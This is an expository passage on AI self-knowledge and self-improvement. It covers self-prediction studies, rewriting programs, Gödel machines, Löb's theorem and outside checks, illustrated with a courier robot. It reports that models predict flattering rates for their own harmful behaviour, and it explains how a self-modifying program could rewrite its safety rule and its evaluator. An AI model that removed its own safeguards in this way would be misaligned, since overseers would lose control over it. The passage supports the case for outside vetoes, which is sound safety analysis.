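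The models did differ in their behavior, so there were model-specific differences to predict. In tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, almost all the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. The models seem to have based their predictions on what AI systems usually do. A courier robot that did the same might predict that it will finish nine jobs in ten because most delivery robots do, and would overlook its own unusual charging rule.

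Asking models about themselves clearly made their predictions more flattering. In tests where a high rate was harmful, models that saw only a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned some narrow self-predictions, but the gains did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. Training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. A correct prediction would have to be a fixed point, meaning that it remained true after the model was trained on it.

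#### Predicting the next answer

Predicting a single answer differs from knowing a general tendency. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) asked models to predict details of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its fifth word. The models had to reply immediately, without writing out the answer first. Across four kinds of task, models generally predicted their own outputs better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

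The other models were not trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, so they were a weaker comparison than the observer in Binder's test. A model could also succeed by starting to compose its answer internally and reporting the fifth word. Its policy already determines that word, so the model needs no separate description of its habits. An outsider lacks this access, but the model would not learn from it how often it gives in to users across a hundred subjects.

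In another task, models made quick predictions about which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its ordinary quick answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have access to their longer-term behaviour, but they also suggest that asking for a prediction leads a model to analyse the dilemma more broadly. More careful analysis would bring a model closer to its reasoned choice even without a self-model.

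#### Information inside the model

A model may contain information about itself that it cannot report. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used the model's own internal activity while it processed the question, and others used a different model's internal activity on the same question.

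Across all questions, classifiers that read a model's own activity had no clear advantage over those that read another model's. But the three models were usually right or wrong on the same questions, so one model's activity could stand in for another's. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics. They suggest that each model's activity contains signs of whether it has retrieved a particular fact. The classifiers show that this information exists, but not that the models use it to judge themselves.

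Other tests give conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment in which models had to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well, so the task didn't require access to that activity.

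The best-supported conclusion is that some information about a model's next answer, or about whether it knows a fact, is easier to get from that model than from another. None of these studies shows that models have accurate general knowledge of their own tendencies. For the courier robot's decision about an offer, a forecast's accuracy matters more than its source. But forecasts based on general knowledge about robots of its kind are least accurate when the courier differs from the others.

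### Learning about oneself by experiment

An agent without privileged access can still experiment on itself. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built small artificial networks with 24 components. He knew the components' roles but did not give them to the learning system. In one role, two components back each other up, so switching off either does little harm but switching off both does a lot. The system switched off components one at a time and in pairs, measured how much the network's output changed, and learned to predict the effects of pairs it had not tried.

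Predictions improved with more experiments. The average error across 30 versions of the network fell from 0.0335 after 4 paired experiments to 0.0148 after 56, and the forecasts became better calibrated. Tomaszewski also shuffled the results so that each pair had the wrong outcome. The error rose to 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the correct results, so the system had learned something specific about the network.

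He then gave the system six pairs of components at a time and asked it to switch off the pair that would change the output least. On a scale where 0 is the best available choice and 1 the worst, random choices scored 0.38 and choices based on the self-model scored 0.26. Adding up the effects of the two single components scored 0.29, which was not a statistically significant difference from the self-model. The self-model was much better when components backed each other up, and much worse in ordinary cases. It also largely failed to identify pairs that work only together.

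These experiments don't test privileged access, because a separate regression program learned from the results, and an outside observer could have run the same program on the same results.

To judge whether a change is an improvement, an agent also needs a standard for evaluating the effect it predicts. The measure in these artificial networks was the distance from the original output, so a change that corrected an error would count as damage.

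### A program that rewrites itself

Zhang and colleagues add such a standard to their bounded introspection program. The resulting self-improvement program has an evaluator V, which scores a simulated run, and a modifier M, which changes the program's text. Each round has five steps:

1. The program recovers its own text, x.
2. It simulates x for at most T steps and records the run.
3. V turns the record into a verdict, such as a score.
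4. M uses the verdict and x to write a new text, x′.
5. The program x′ takes over and starts the next round.

If f(x) is the record of the simulated run together with the text, and V passes the text on with its verdict, the successor is

x′ = M(V(f(x)))

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can do this with its own text. V and M are part of that text, so the program can also change how it evaluates and modifies itself.

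Suppose the courier simulates a shift with its charging threshold at 20 and finds that it abandons many jobs. M proposes a threshold of 10. V has scored only the old program, so the courier must also simulate the new one before it can compare them. Zhang and colleagues allow for this extra simulation.

The time limit can exclude losses that a change causes later. Suppose the simulation covers half an hour, in which the courier with the lower threshold completes a delivery and earns 10. An hour later, it would run out of power in the street and lose 60. The program approves the change because the loss comes after the simulation ends.

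### Is introspection a threshold?

Von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which they call introspection. A system that can simulate itself well enough to find and correct its faults could keep improving, and one that cannot would stall or get worse.

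The formal version of the conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a working part, a stored description of that part, and an interpreter that can rebuild the program from the description. Two theorems support the conjecture.

The first states that a program with this architecture can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes. In the proof, M works through all possible texts in order and V accepts every change. Once the target text has appeared as stored data, a final change installs it.

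The proof doesn't quite fit the definition, which requires the program to use its own V and M at each step. The proof replaces them with others chosen to reach the target. A program whose own M always returns the text unchanged satisfies the definition but never becomes anything else. The proof does show that for every target, some choice of V and M leads there. But it doesn't show that the program improves, since a program that accepts every change will go through bad versions as readily as good ones.

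The second theorem states that a finite system must have the architecture with a description and an interpreter if it receives no copy of its code from outside and can work out and carry out any edit to itself. The proof uses the empty edit, which changes nothing. To carry it out, the system must output its whole text, so it must be able to produce a complete description of itself.

This assumes that every edit involves writing out a complete new program. A courier that changes a 20 to a 10 in one memory cell doesn't have to write out the rest of its software. Even if the theorem holds, it applies to systems that can rewrite every part of themselves. An agent might improve for a long time by changing only its maps and a few rules.

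The link between complete self-modification and sustained improvement remains an assumption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not guarantee better performance, which also depends on V, M and the objective.

Their account of von Neumann's machines gives another reason to doubt the conjecture. Random changes to a self-reproducing machine's description can produce useful features that its descendants inherit. With selection, a population can improve this way even though no machine simulates itself. Zhang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a system to compute its own changes. This requirement makes the conjecture more plausible but limits it to one way of improving.

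As evidence, Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which language models stopped improving after a few rounds of revising their own answers, or reasoned worse when they had no outside feedback. A poor self-model could cause this, but so could a poor evaluator. Researchers could separate the two by keeping V and M fixed, varying the self-model's accuracy, and looking for a sudden change in how long improvement continues. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold is sharp and have no single scale for measuring it.

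### No general test for improvement

No program can decide, for every proposed change, whether it would be an improvement. Suppose the courier had such a test. For any program X, we could write new courier software that runs X and then makes every delivery perfectly. If X finishes, the new software is an improvement, leaving aside the time X takes. If X runs forever, the robot never makes a delivery, so the new software is not an improvement. The test would thus reveal whether X ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this for every X.

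Zhang and colleagues derive the general result from Rice's theorem. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Reaching a given level of performance is such a property.

Despite this result, the courier can still judge particular changes, such as a new charging threshold. It can also replace the question with one that has a computable answer. Zhang and colleagues ask only how a program performs in its first T steps, which the courier can find out by running the program for that long, but this leaves out everything that happens later. Alternatively, the courier can accept only changes that it can prove are improvements, which means rejecting some good ones.

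### Gödel machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes the second approach. One part of the machine works on its ordinary tasks while another searches for proofs about possible rewrites. Its axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's initial software. The machine may rewrite almost any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after it proves a statement of this form:

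expected future reward from making this rewrite now > expected future reward from continuing to search

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this guarantee requires consistent axioms, meaning axioms that do not lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can be false, so the guarantee also depends on how accurately they describe the world. For example, if the courier's axioms put its battery drain at half the true rate, they may be consistent and still allow a proof that a disastrous rewrite is best.

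Zhang and colleagues also argue that their self-improvement program is equivalent to a Gödel machine if V becomes a proof checker and M becomes a proof searcher. The two then make the same rewrites in the same order. The Gödel machine's guarantee comes from its proofs, so it does not extend to a program that only scores simulated runs. A Gödel machine may also find no suitable proof and so never change.

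### Trusting a successor

Proof becomes harder to use when the new program will rely on proofs of its own. Suppose the courier takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe. It wants to install a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs faster. The successor will act on proofs that the courier has never seen, so the courier wants to prove, for every statement P, that

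if P is provable, then P is true

Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, rules this out. The courier's axioms can prove this sentence for a statement P only if they also prove P, so proving it for every P would mean proving everything, including 0 = 1. If they proved it only for some statements, the courier would have to find the proofs of those statements in advance, so it would gain nothing from the successor's faster search.

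The courier could instead approve a successor with weaker axioms. If it assumes that a weaker set of axioms proves only truths, it can trust a successor that uses that set. But the successor must choose a still weaker set for its own successor, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem for self-modifying agents in 2013. A Gödel machine has the same problem if the value of a rewrite depends on trusting everything that a new proof searcher will prove.

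Löb's theorem rules out one way of establishing trust in the successor, a general proof from the agent's own axioms. It does not show that the successor is unsafe, and the agent can still rely on other evidence.

One way to address the obstacle is to use probabilities instead of proofs. In 2013, Christiano and colleagues described a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. If its probability for a statement lies strictly between two bounds, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact, but it may be uncertain of the exact value. A sentence that amounts to "my probability for this sentence is below 1/2" can then have a probability of exactly 1/2 without contradiction, much as a reflective oracle handles a robot that does the opposite of what is predicted. Zhang and colleagues call this a partial way around the obstacle. Their own program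 requires only approximate trust in the successor over the next T steps.

If the courier has only approximate trust in each change, the risk accumulates over many changes. If each change has a 0.99 chance of being safe, independently of the others, the chance that 100 changes are all safe is only 0.37. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, the courier could allow a risk of 2.5 per cent for the first change and 1.25 per cent for the second, halving the limit for each later change. But it would need about 120 trials without a failure for good evidence that the first change's risk is below 2.5 per cent, and this number doubles with each change, so the tenth would need more than 60,000 trials.

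### Checks from outside

More trials do not help if the assessor has the same fault as the system it assesses. Suppose the courier's battery gauge always reads 10 points too high. The planner, the self-model and the evaluator all use the gauge, so the predicted readings match the recorded ones and both models pass their tests. The courier could then approve a charging threshold of 10, although its battery is empty at that reading. A meter at the charging station would reveal the fault because it doesn't depend on the gauge.

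A second assessor is useful only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first one's. In the tests by Ashuach and colleagues, pairs of language models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematical ones. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time, and are both right or both wrong on 80 per cent of questions, then they are both wrong on 10 per cent, which is half of each model's mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on only 4 per cent.

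An outside check can also protect rules that a self-modifying agent might remove. Zhang and colleagues point out that the program can rewrite both a safety rule in its own text and the evaluator that enforces the rule. They conclude that a firm limit has to be somewhere the program can't change it, in separate hardware or with people who can veto a change. Their argument relies on the theorem that a program can turn itself into any other, so it shows that some choices of V and M would remove the rule, not that every self-improving program will. A program whose M never changes the rule would keep it, but a designer who lets M itself change can't count on this without checking the later versions.

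An outside checker can't decide in general whether a change is an improvement either. But it can refuse every change it can't verify, and it can compare the agent's forecasts with outcomes the agent didn't measure itself. For the courier, a customer's confirmation that the parcel arrived is a simple check of this kind.
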